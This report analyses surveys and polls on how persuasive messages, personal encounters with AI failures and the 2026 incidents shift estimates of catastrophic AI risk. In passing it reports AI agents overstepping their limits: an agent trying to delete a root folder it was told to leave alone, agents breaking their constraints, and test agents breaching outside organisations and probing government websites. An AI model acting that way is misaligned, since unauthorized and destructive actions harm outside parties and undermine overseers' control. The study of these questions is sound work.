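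The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimates also rose, from 17 per cent before the event to 28 per cent afterwards. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Unchanged | Estimate fell | Average change (points) |
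| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

People new to the arguments changed their views most, which makes sense if the others had already heard them. But the survey asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just changed their minds might well have decided that they hadn't really known the arguments before, which would produce the same pattern. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people.

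Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Without a control group, nobody can say how much of the six points came from that pressure. The researchers could have split the audience at random and given half the second survey before the talk began. Even that would not have separated the effect of the talk from that of the discussion.

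Another 40 people answered only the first survey. Perhaps some left because the talk bored or annoyed them. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise among all 129 respondents to that survey would be 6.4 × 89 ÷ 129, or about 4.4 points.

The audience was also unusual. AI researchers' median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5 per cent, though that question did not assume that companies proceed unimpeded. In a poll of American voters the same year, 70 per cent agreed that extinction from AI should be a global priority. People who spend an evening on a book with that title may be more open to its argument than people who don't, so the six points can't be assumed to apply to the public.

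### Do concrete harms move people more?

Campaigners disagree about whether to mention extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about threats to jobs and children are better at getting people to act than messages about extinction. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and say they aim to mobilise the public behind AI regulation. They take extinction seriously, and think that rules won by campaigning on everyday harms could also reduce the risk of it.

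An October 2025 experiment tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so sampling error is not the main problem. A forced choice ranks the 18 messages but doesn't show whether any of them alarmed people, or would change a risk rating or get anyone to sign a petition. Each theme also had only three messages, a small sample of what could be said about it. Mental health scored badly largely because of one odd line about an AI therapist, and without that line the theme came out neutral.

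The results don't fit the contrast between concrete and catastrophic risks very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are catastrophic, seem to have done better than those about inequality and mental health. People may have disliked vagueness, or talk of machines taking over, more than the size of the disaster.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people dismiss messages about extinction because reminders of death make them defensive, although they concede that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines and Johanna's frightening article both raised ratings of existential risk, so people don't simply dismiss such messages. Johanna's article also produced the most support for a pause in AI development. The campaigners could still be right that these messages don't lead people to act, since a person may accept that the risk is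 higher than she thought and yet do nothing.

### How much changes, and for how long

A short message seems to raise ratings of catastrophic risk by a few per cent of the scale, or stated probabilities by an average of one to seven percentage points. The larger figures come from studies without a control group and are probably too high.

None of these researchers report asking the same people again weeks later. Otto mentions earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, and if that held here, his 6.8 points would shrink to 3.4. If Hoes and Gilardi's 0.25-point effect had halved after a month, and ratings on the five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, the researchers would need to reach about 1,450 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the remaining effect.

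An average shift can also be compared with the differences between people. If half the sample sees a message and half doesn't, the message explains

R² = d² ÷ (d² + 4)

of the variance in ratings, where d is the shift in standard deviations. With the same assumed standard deviation, d is 0.25 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.21, and R² is about 1 per cent. That is no more than a trait explains if it correlates with the ratings at 0.1, even though the message is only minutes old.

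Participants arrive with years of news, films and conversations behind them, and five headlines add very little to that, so the other 99 per cent should not be credited to personality. Between December 2022 and April 2023, while ChatGPT was widely covered in the news, the share of Americans in the Existential Risk Observatory's samples who named AI as a possible cause of human extinction before seeing any message rose from 6.9 to 12.3 per cent. At Harvard, familiarity with the arguments was unrelated to people's estimates before the event, but afterwards the less familiar gave higher estimates. Researchers surveying them later could easily have mistaken this difference, which one evening had created, for a lasting one.

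Some of the disagreement may not be stable. In the AI Impacts poll, about a third of people changed their estimate within minutes. Those who answered with a slider changed most often, presumably because they couldn't find the same spot again. Asking people twice, a few months apart and with no message in between, would show how much of the disagreement lasts. If the two sets of answers correlated at 0.6, roughly 60 per cent of the variance would be stable, and no combination of traits could explain more than that.

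## Personal experience of AI failures

Reading about AI danger for a few minutes hardly changes people's ratings of catastrophic risk. Seeing an AI system fail in their own work could affect their ratings more, because they don't have to trust a journalist or campaigner. It is less clear whether such a failure would raise or lower their ratings.

If a chatbot overlooks Kenya and tells a quiz writer that no African country starts with K, she may decide that such software will not take over the world any time soon. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser or file storage. If an agent tries to delete files that an engineer told it to leave alone, he may decide that such systems are hard to control.

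Either of them could also draw the opposite conclusion. The quiz writer might worry that hospitals and armies are buying systems this unreliable, and the engineer might find it reassuring that a security check stopped the deletion.

### How far one failure should move an estimate

Once a person has decided what a failure means, Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the failure if a catastrophe is coming ÷ chance of it if not)

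A probability of 5 per cent equals odds of 1 to 19. If the engineer thinks the attempted deletion is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, his odds become 2 to 19, and his estimate rises to 2 ÷ 21, or about 9.5 per cent. The quiz writer also starts at 5 per cent, but she thinks her chatbot's mistake is only 0.8 times as likely in such a world, because dangerous AI would have to be cleverer. Her odds fall to 0.8 to 19, and her estimate to about 4 per cent.

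An average can hide such changes. If 18 per cent of people react like the engineer and 82 per cent like the quiz writer, the average stays at 5 per cent even though everyone has changed their mind. The failures would have created a disagreement, but a researcher who looked only at averages would conclude that they made no difference.

The effect also depends on how surprising the failure is. Someone who already expected agents to misbehave, whether or not AI leads to catastrophe, would put the likelihood ratio close to 1 and learn almost nothing about the risk. Repeated failures add up only if each is new evidence. Five independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 2 would raise an estimate from 5 to 63 per cent, but five invented quotations from the same chatbot should count for little more than one.

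These ratios are invented, and real people may not reason this way. Guingrich and Graziano's experiment can't show whether they do, since its participants chatted for only ten minutes and presumably saw nothing alarming. No well-known study compares people's own experience of AI failures with their estimates of catastrophic risk, though one may exist. Most research on the effects of AI errors is about trust in the tool that made them.

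### Trust in the tool

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports experiments in which people chose whether to tie their rewards to the forecasts of a statistical algorithm or a person. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human forecaster. People lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after the same mistake.

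One explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect. According to *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, users with this expectation take any error as a sign that the whole system is inadequate, but blame a person's error on circumstances. Under Bayes' rule, errors are stronger evidence of inadequacy when people didn't expect the system to make any.

Algorithm aversion has limits. In the experiments in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, it disappeared when participants learned that the AI's earlier error had been small. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. Some people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's in the first place, and *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* concludes from a review of this research that resistance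 to AI advice is neither universal nor stable. Errors by chatbots may also provoke a milder reaction than errors by forecasting formulas. As *The guarded engagement loop* points out, someone who catches a chatbot in an error can keep using it but ask it for different things.

These findings are about trust in AI tools, not catastrophic risk. Trust in a tool is a judgement about whether it will do its current task properly, while a catastrophic risk rating concerns what more capable future systems might do to everyone. The quiz writer trusts her chatbot less and is also less worried about extinction. A programmer may trust an agent with all his code because it is so capable, and be frightened of it for the same reason. A loss of trust could therefore go with a higher, lower or unchanged rating of catastrophic risk, and researchers can find out which only by asking about both.

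### Failures of an imaginary chatbot

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth et al., 2026) surveyed 960 American adults online in August 2025 about failures of generative AI. Each participant read one of 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso. The scenarios covered 12 kinds of failure, and many were based on real incidents. In one, Waso suggests a recipe with a nut-based cereal to someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy. In another, a version of Waso marketed as a robot vet recommends putting down a dog that has diarrhoea.

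About half the participants, chosen at random, read only the situation, such as cooking for the friend, and had to think of something that could go wrong. The other half also read what did go wrong. Everyone then described a possible consequence. With 24 scenarios in two versions, only about 20 people read each one.

Before the scenario, participants said whether they had had a good or a bad experience with generative AI. About 93 per cent used it, and most of them recalled a good experience but no bad one. Yet they evidently knew that chatbots make mistakes. When the first half had to say what could go wrong, 27 per cent of the answers mentioned false information and 28 per cent mentioned other poor output. People may have heard about such errors from others, or they may not count an error as a bad experience if they spotted it in time.

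Participants also explained what they thought of AI's impact in general. About 43 per cent of the answers were entirely positive. The most common worries were job losses (13 per cent), environmental damage (12) and the loss of creativity or critical thinking (10). The scenarios brought out more specific risks, as these four examples show:

| Situation | Risks named without the failure | What Waso did | Risks named with the failure |
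| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research on a public figure for an assignment | Trouble at school or college, false beliefs | Gave wrong information | Trouble at school or college |
| Question about a property line | Legal trouble, financial loss | Cited a law that doesn't exist | Legal trouble |
| Search for fun places nearby | Lost time, injury | Gave a real person's name, email address and phone number | Disclosure of private information |
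| Proofreading an article about a female executive | Trouble at work | Changed "she" to "he" throughout | Stereotyping |

Li and colleagues conclude that people named much the same risks whether or not they read about the failure. That is true of the first two examples but not of the others, and in about ten of the 24 scenarios, the risks named most often with and without the description did not overlap at all. The description seems to have made little difference when people could easily think of the failure themselves, such as a chatbot getting the law wrong, and more when they couldn't, such as a chatbot giving out a stranger's phone number.

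The survey had no question about catastrophic risk. Adding one at the end would have made a useful experiment, because roughly 480 people had read about a failure and 480 had not. Groups of that size give researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations. However, reading about Waso's mistakes is a weak substitute for being harmed by a chatbot's mistakes.

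### Two weeks of warnings

In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) made people notice more of the failures in their own chatbot conversations. They gave a browser extension to 45 people who used chatbots for at least an hour a day. The extension used a second AI model to check every answer for problems such as invented facts, overconfidence and flattery. In the first week, it recorded these problems without showing them. In the second, it displayed a small warning under each answer where it found one.

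The second model flagged 43 per cent of the answers in the first week and 44 per cent in the second, so the answers apparently got no worse. But the participants' average rating of how correct chatbots are fell from 4.07 to 3.87 on a five-point scale, a small but statistically significant drop. Their overall trust in chatbots hardly changed, going from 3.27 to 3.20.

The participants didn't become more worried about AI either. The surveys asked about six risks, including privacy, bias and manipulation. Average worry fell for five of them, but none of the changes was significant after correction for the number of tests. Still, 44 of the 45 participants agreed that the extension had made them more aware of possible harms. The warnings may have reassured people as well as alarming them, since one participant felt more comfortable trusting the answers that had no warning.

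The trial had no control group, so the drop in perceived correctness could have other causes. Participants knew what the extension was for and earned part of their payment by rating its warnings, so they may have felt they ought to have learned something. With only 45 people, the trial could also have missed modest changes in concern. All six risks were fairly ordinary, so the results are weak evidence of how the same people would have rated the chance of a catastrophe.

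The warnings also had little effect on what people did. Participants questioned, checked or corrected the chatbot after 8.7 per cent of the flagged answers in the first week, when they couldn't see the flags, and after 10.8 per cent in the second. Elangovan and colleagues found no significant change when they compared each participant's two weeks. General advice to be sceptical doesn't seem to work much better. *Interacting with fallible AI* describes four experiments in which some participants were told to distrust the AI and check all its advice. Only one experiment showed any benefit to their performance.

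### What builders of AI agents see

Developers see failures that most people know only from news reports. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents for customers or staff. The interviews lasted about an hour each and covered the developers' awareness of risks and their motivation and ability to deal with them.

The developers were most aware of risks that came from the features that make agents useful. Nineteen talked about inaccuracy, which is a bigger problem in agents because one error leads to others. For example, an agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake. Ten described threats to the systems that agents connect to. One of them had an agent that tried to delete a root folder, which contains all the other folders, and this attracted the attention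 of the cybersecurity team. Eight mentioned agents breaking their rules, one of whom said that the constraints on the agent "are not really constraints".

The developers' motivation to address a risk depended largely on whether it threatened the product. They gave priority to risks that could spoil the agent's work (mentioned by 14), put off users (13), cause failures after launch (12) or break regulations (11). They paid less attention to wider harms such as job losses. Twenty-two developers said that safeguards increased the engineering work, and 15 described risks they saw as partly or wholly another team's responsibility.

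Many of the developers' safeguards worked by limiting the agent's autonomy. Fifteen developers fixed some of its actions or answers in advance, eight restricted its tools or environment, and seven had a person approve or revise what it did. The developers also lacked reliable ways to test whether these measures worked.

Personal experience of AI failures could make people more or less worried about catastrophic risk. An engineer who stops an agent from deleting files by removing its access may come to see unauthorized actions as ordinary bugs. But one developer complained that the more you limit an agent's tools, the less valuable it becomes, and another engineer might infer from this that competition will push companies to remove the limits.

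Lee and colleagues didn't ask which inference their participants drew. The counts show only how many people mentioned a subject after the researchers prompted them with lists of product risks. Everyone interviewed had already worked on such risks at one company, so the sample excludes developers who ignore them. Because the interviews took place at a single point in time, they can't show whether an agent's misbehaviour changed anyone's mind.

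### Risks that developers have met before

An older survey does compare developers who have often encountered a risk with those who haven't, though it covered two ordinary project risks unrelated to AI catastrophe. Murakami, Tsunoda and Campos (2022), in *Analyzing and Calibrating Risk Assessment by Software Developers*, surveyed 69 professionals at a Japanese software conference in 2017. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how much each risk would affect a project's success and said how often they had encountered it.

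| Average rating of impact (number of people) | Met rarely | Met occasionally | Met often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure to gain users' commitment | 6.4 (22) | 7.7 (29) | 8.6 (18) |
| Insufficient or unsuitable staff | 8.4 (5) | 8.3 (35) | 8.0 (29) |

Developers who had often failed to gain users' commitment rated this risk as more serious, a statistically significant difference. Those who had often had staffing problems rated that risk as slightly less serious, but the difference could easily be due to chance, especially as only five people had rarely had such problems. Murakami and colleagues did not calculate a single correlation between experience and impact because the relation was not linear and differed between the two risks.

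For one of the risks, user commitment, people who had often met the problem also agreed more closely in their ratings. The standard deviation was 1.4 in this group and 3.0 among people who had rarely met the problem. This may be partly because the first group's average of 8.6 on a ten-point scale left less room for variation. Ratings for staffing did not show a similar difference in spread.

Experience of AI failures may not work the same way. A developer who has often been short of staff has experienced the exact harm in question. Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so even the engineer whose agent deleted a folder against instructions has to decide whether that was a small version of one or something quite different.

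### Who remembers failures

The software developers and the people who read about Waso all reported their own history of AI failures, so memory could create a link between failures and worry even if the failures themselves had no effect. Someone who already thinks AI is dangerous may pay more attention to its mistakes and recall them more easily.

For example, suppose 100 worried and 100 unworried people have all experienced the same number of AI failures. If 60 of the worried people and 30 of the unworried people remember one, the correlation between worry and remembered failures is about 0.3. That is stronger than most of the links between personality and views of AI, even though the failures in this example did not affect anyone's level of worry.

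In a survey by Li and her team, most of the 63 people who didn't use generative AI recalled no experience of it, but more recalled a bad experience than a good one. Perhaps they dislike AI and remember what confirms their opinion. But a bad experience could equally have made them give up on AI, in which case their memories are accurate and the failure did change their minds.

Satisfied users may make the opposite mistake and overlook failures. When a chatbot gives a useless answer, someone who likes it may blame her own wording and forget the failure. In the first week of the warning trial, the second AI model flagged more than two in five answers, yet participants' average rating of chatbots' correctness over the preceding month was above 4 out of 5. The comparison is rough, since most of the flagged problems were minor and some were probably false alarms. In a test on 100 conversations,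 the model's assessment of whether there was a problem matched the researchers' in only 75. But if people overlook even half of the real failures, their memories are a poor measure of how many they have encountered.

Software logs would record AI failures without relying on people's memory, but they wouldn't show which failures people noticed. A failure that nobody noticed can't have changed anyone's estimate of catastrophic risk, and worried people may notice more failures because they check answers more carefully. Researchers would therefore need to ask people for their estimates before the first failure, then have them record each failure on the day they notice it.

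## Polls before and after the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the news reported a few incidents in which AI agents under test had entered the computer systems of outside companies. An AI failure at work usually affects one person or team, but anyone who followed the news could read about these incidents. If such incidents change how people rate the danger of AI, polls that asked the same question before and after July should show a difference.

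- 16 July: Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking ability, according to its August report on the incident.
- 30 July: Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported.
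- 26 August: METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test had joined the attack on Hugging Face.
- Around 9 September: Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters.
- By 25 September: OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press.

### A three-point rise

Reuters and Ipsos have asked Americans several times since March 2026 whether AI is having a positive or negative effect on society. In the poll that ended on 20 September, 39 per cent of 1,277 adults said negative, up from 36 per cent in August and the highest share so far, The Straits Times reports. Eleven per cent said positive. The question measures people's general outlook on AI and doesn't mention catastrophe.

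A rise of three points between two samples could easily be chance. The standard error of the difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ the sample sizes. If the August sample was also 1,277, this comes to 1.92 percentage points. Only differences above 1.96 × 1.92 ≈ 3.8 points would then be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If opinion had not changed at all, a gap of three points or more would still appear about 12 per cent of the time. A larger August sample would help a little. With 4,500 people, the threshold would be about 3.0 points and the rise would be borderline.

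A reading that is "the highest so far" is also weaker evidence of a change in opinion than it sounds. If the pollsters asked every month from March to September and opinion never changed, the September reading would still have a one-in-seven chance of being the highest.

The dates are a bigger problem than the sample size. Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made their first disclosures by August, so comparing August with September could show the effect of later news but not of those disclosures. Measuring the effect of the July incidents would require comparing August with June, but the September report shows only that the earlier readings were below 39 per cent. If 30 per cent said negative in June, the incidents may have mattered a good deal, but if 38 per cent did, opinion of AI improved slightly after them.

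Quinnipiac's question about daily life is better timed, because it was asked both before and after the first disclosures and the September warnings. In September, 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which Quinnipiac University Poll describes as little changed from March. This is the clearest evidence that the incidents did not make people much more negative about AI. But agents that break into a software company don't harm most people in their daily lives, so someone could become more afraid of losing control of AI and still expect it to help with everyday tasks such as email.

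### Worry that was already there

Several surveys published in 2026 show a lot of worry, but people answered many of them before July, so the incidents can't account for all of it.

Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), published on 20 October, describes Chapman University's annual survey of fears, in which AI made the top ten for the first time. Fear of AI harming the political process came third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and fear of AI hurting the economy came seventh. But Chapman collected the answers in the spring, months before the attack on Hugging Face became known.

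Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults conducted on 22–28 June, less than three weeks before the first disclosure. It found that 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Among people over 30, most of the increase happened in the first two years, while concern among younger adults kept rising and reached 55 per cent.

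A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults earlier in June found that 73 per cent were worried about the increased use of AI, up from 68 per cent in 2023, according to CNA's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*. Worry had levelled off on a similar question from YouGov. The share of Americans who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025), and was 46 per cent in the spring poll of 1,099 adults (YouGov, 2026). Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI became less favourable in 2026 after improving for two years, but an annual survey can't show in which month they changed.

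These polls make good baselines because their samples are large. A repeat of Pew's poll with the same sample size could detect a change of about 2.3 points. The August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, described in Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025), was larger, with 4,446 adults. It found that 71 per cent were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. A repeat of that question could detect a change of about 1.9 points.

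None of these questions is about catastrophic risk, however, and worry about AI in general may not rise and fall with worry about catastrophe. The Chapman survey found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. YouGov found the reverse when it asked about the end of humanity in April 2023. Of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63 per cent were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them.

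### Concern about the end of the human race

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. This is the longest of the series that deal directly with existential risk.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
| --- | --- |
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
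| June 2025 | 43% |
| September 2026 | liberals 61%, conservatives 44% |

The first poll had 20,810 respondents, and the November 2023 poll, from YouGov (2023), had 1,989. The 2024 poll, reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, surveyed 1,110 adults, and the June 2025 poll surveyed 1,112.

Concern about extinction fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, then rose by six between March and June 2025. With about 1,100 people in each poll, chance would rarely produce a rise of more than about four points. So the 2025 rise seems to have been real, and it came a year before the first incident on the list. A similar rise in the summer of 2026 would be weak evidence that the incidents had increased concern.

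The rise among liberals, from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, is too large to be ordinary fluctuation. But the two readings are three years apart, and most of the rise may have come before July 2026. In the June Reuters/Ipsos poll, Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to worry that AI could put someone in their household out of work (61 per cent against 47 per cent).

The incidents alone do not explain well why the rise occurred among liberals alone, since conservatives could read about the same hacked companies. The rise is easier to explain if people take their cue from politicians. The independent senator Bernie Sanders proposed in September to ban the development of superhuman AI, while President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax". In October, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, ABC News reports.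 The incidents may still have contributed if liberals were readier to see them as confirmation of what they already suspected.

YouGov's question measures concern, which depends on more than perceived likelihood, so it may also miss a change in how likely people think extinction is. Someone who was "very concerned" in 2023 because extinction would be so terrible has no reason to answer differently now, even if the incidents doubled her estimate of the probability.

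A question about likelihood would be more sensitive, and *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) provides a good baseline. It describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, in which 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6 per cent of all the voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. The six-point gap between that 27 per cent and the 33 per cent in ABC's October poll does not show that fear of extinction rose over the summer, because a person can call a 10 per cent chance of extinction a "high risk" without thinking extinction likely, and ABC asked all adults, not only voters. Asking Jain's question again would show whether it rose, since a poll of the same size could detect a change of about 2.2 points.

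### What else happened in September

Most of the polls taken after the incidents date from September, when Americans were hearing about AI danger from several sources. A researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned because he feared AI could be on a path to wiping out humanity. On 12 September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and the heads of other AI companies agreed. The press covered all of this heavily.

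Public First started its poll on extinction for Politico the next day. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) notes that the firm collected its answers just as the warnings were making headlines. CBS, Reuters/Ipsos and the Economist followed within a week or so. YouGov ran the Economist's poll on 18–21 September and reported it in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also followed a week of warnings. If these polls picked up a real increase in concern, the incidents, the resignation, the executives or the news coverage of all three could have caused it.

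Other news could have made people more negative about AI in general. Companies had been announcing job cuts linked to AI since the spring. Opposition to data centres hardened over the same months, and the midterm elections on 3 November gave politicians a reason to talk about both.

The causes also overlap. Amodei might not have called for a slower pace if AI agents had behaved well all summer. If so, part of his essay's effect is an indirect effect of the incidents, and a pollster who removed the influence of the September warnings would underestimate how much the incidents mattered.

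### Three ways to separate the causes

One option is to compare people who had heard the news with people who had not. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent of respondents had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. If that news caused the whole three-point rise since August, the figure should have risen by about 4.3 points (3 ÷ 0.69) among those respondents and not at all among the other 31 per cent.

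The published figures can't show whether this happened. People who follow AI news may have been more worried all along, so their level of worry in September is weak evidence without knowing how much each group changed since August. To measure that change, the pollsters would have to interview the same people again, because nobody could have known in August which respondents would follow the later news. The pollsters would also need a separate question about the hacked companies, because someone can hear of one story without the other.

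A second option is to use interview dates. If a poll happens to be running when a company discloses an incident, people who answered the day before can serve as a comparison group for people who answered the day after. Almost nothing else will have changed in two days. People who answer late in a poll do tend to differ from those who answer at once, though, so the researcher has to check that the two groups are alike in age, politics and so on. The method also captures only the immediate reaction.

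A third poll is a panel, in which the same people answer the same questions more than once. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed 1,330 American adults between 17 February and 20 March, and 1,241 of them again in June and July. In the second round, 39 per cent of the full sample expected AI's impact on the country over ten years to be negative and 18 per cent expected it to be positive.

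A panel is more precise because stable differences between people cancel out. The standard error of the change is

√( 2p(1 − p)(1 − r)/n )

where r is the correlation between a person's first and second answers. With 1,241 people, a share of 39 per cent and an assumed correlation of 0.6, a change of 2.4 points would be significant. Two separate samples of that size would need a change of 3.8.

Some of the Annenberg interviews took place between 7 and 19 July, before and after Hugging Face's disclosure on the 16th. Probably no more than a couple of hundred people answered after the disclosure, and even with 200, their answers would have to differ from the earlier ones by more than about 7 points for the difference to be significant. OpenAI also did not establish that its agents were responsible until 20 July. The second round is therefore best treated as another poll from before the incidents.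 A third round with the same people, including a question about extinction and one about which news they had heard, would be more useful than any single poll taken in September.

### Experts and company staff

Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, said in September that there was a more than 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade. Unlike most polls, this gives a probability for a specific outcome by a given date. But it is one person's estimate, and without an earlier one for the same outcome and period, we can't tell whether the incidents changed his mind.

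The same is true of the resignation and of Amodei's essay. Staff who go public are not a random sample of AI developers, and colleagues who found the incidents reassuring, because someone caught the agents, had little reason to say so publicly. A call for a slower pace is also a policy position, which an executive may support because he thinks the danger has grown, because he has long considered it serious and now sees an opportunity to act, or because he wants his competitors to slow down.

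Signed letters have a related weakness. In 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatures don't show whether a signatory put that risk at 1 per cent or 90 per cent. They also don't show how many people read the letter without signing it. If 500 employees sign a letter, they could be most of the staff who read it or a small fraction, and if a second letter gets 600 signatures, it may only have reached more people.

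Repeated surveys of experts at least partly avoid these problems. AI Impacts asked AI researchers in the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 per cent both times, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. These systems may have surprised researchers less than they surprised the public. The median can also hide changes in opinion when so many people choose round numbers.

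AI Impacts' 2023 survey, O'Donovan's survey and the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues all predate the incidents and could serve as baselines. Repeating the Delphi study with the same specialists would be particularly useful because they already rated AI with dangerous capabilities as the greatest danger in autumn 2025. If their average estimate of that danger has hardly changed, the incidents were presumably about what they expected.

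### Three nuclear accidents

Polls on nuclear power give some idea of how much a famous accident can change opinion. CBS, at first with the New York Times, asked Americans over several decades whether they approved of building more nuclear power plants.

| Poll | Approve |
| --- | --- |
| 1977 | 69% |
| 1979, after Three Mile Island | 46% |
| 1986, after Chernobyl | 34% |
| 2008 | 57% |
| 2011, after Fukushima | 43% |

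Approval of new nuclear power plants was 23 points lower after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island than two years earlier, and 14 points lower after Fukushima than in 2008. Both differences are several times larger than the three points in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. The accidents may not explain the whole change, because opinion may already have been shifting between polls. Approval also measures support for a policy rather than perceived risk, and it depends on other things, such as the price of oil.

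Such a shift seems to last longer among people closer to the accident. In a Gallup poll taken in the first week of March 2011, just before the Fukushima disaster, 57 per cent of Americans favoured nuclear power, and the figure was the same a year later. In Japan, where many thousands of people had to leave their homes, polls by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun did not find a majority in favour of restarting reactors until 2023.

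Vivianne Visschers and Michael Siegrist surveyed the same 790 people in Switzerland before and after the Fukushima accident. Acceptance of nuclear power fell, as did its perceived benefits and trust in those responsible for it. Because the same people answered both times, the panel could also show who had changed their minds, which two separate samples could not.

### Accidents as signals

Nobody died immediately in the Three Mile Island accident, and experts expected few if any later deaths from the radiation. The accident still had enormous consequences, including stricter regulation and greater opposition to nuclear power. In his 1987 article, Slovic explained that people treat some accidents as signs of worse to come. A small accident can alarm a whole country if people see it this way, as they may when the system seems poorly understood. A train crash that kills many passengers causes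 little upheaval beyond the families affected, because people think they understand trains and learn hardly anything new from one crash about the next.

Under Bayes' rule, an event is a signal if it is much more likely when the technology is dangerous than when it is safe, regardless of the number of victims.

The incidents of 2026 seem like the kind that should provoke a strong reaction under Slovic's theory. They killed nobody, but they involved an unfamiliar technology, and OpenAI and Hugging Face both failed at first to realise what it was doing. Yet Quinnipiac's figures barely changed, and the change in the Reuters/Ipsos figures was small enough to be due to chance.

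One possible reason is that many people didn't see the incidents as a sign of anything larger. A nuclear meltdown that engineers stop in time is plainly a smaller version of the disaster people fear. The link between a hacked software company and human extinction is less direct, so people may have seen the case as just another hack. Others may already have been worried enough that the news didn't surprise them. Voters who had told Jain's pollsters in early June that extinction was likely had little room to become more alarmed.

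Pollsters could tell these two groups apart by describing the Hugging Face incident and asking whether it makes a much larger one more likely, less likely or neither, and whether the respondent would have expected something like it a year earlier. People who thought the incident was no evidence about larger ones would answer "neither" to the first question, while people who had already taken the risk of such incidents into account would answer "yes" to the second.
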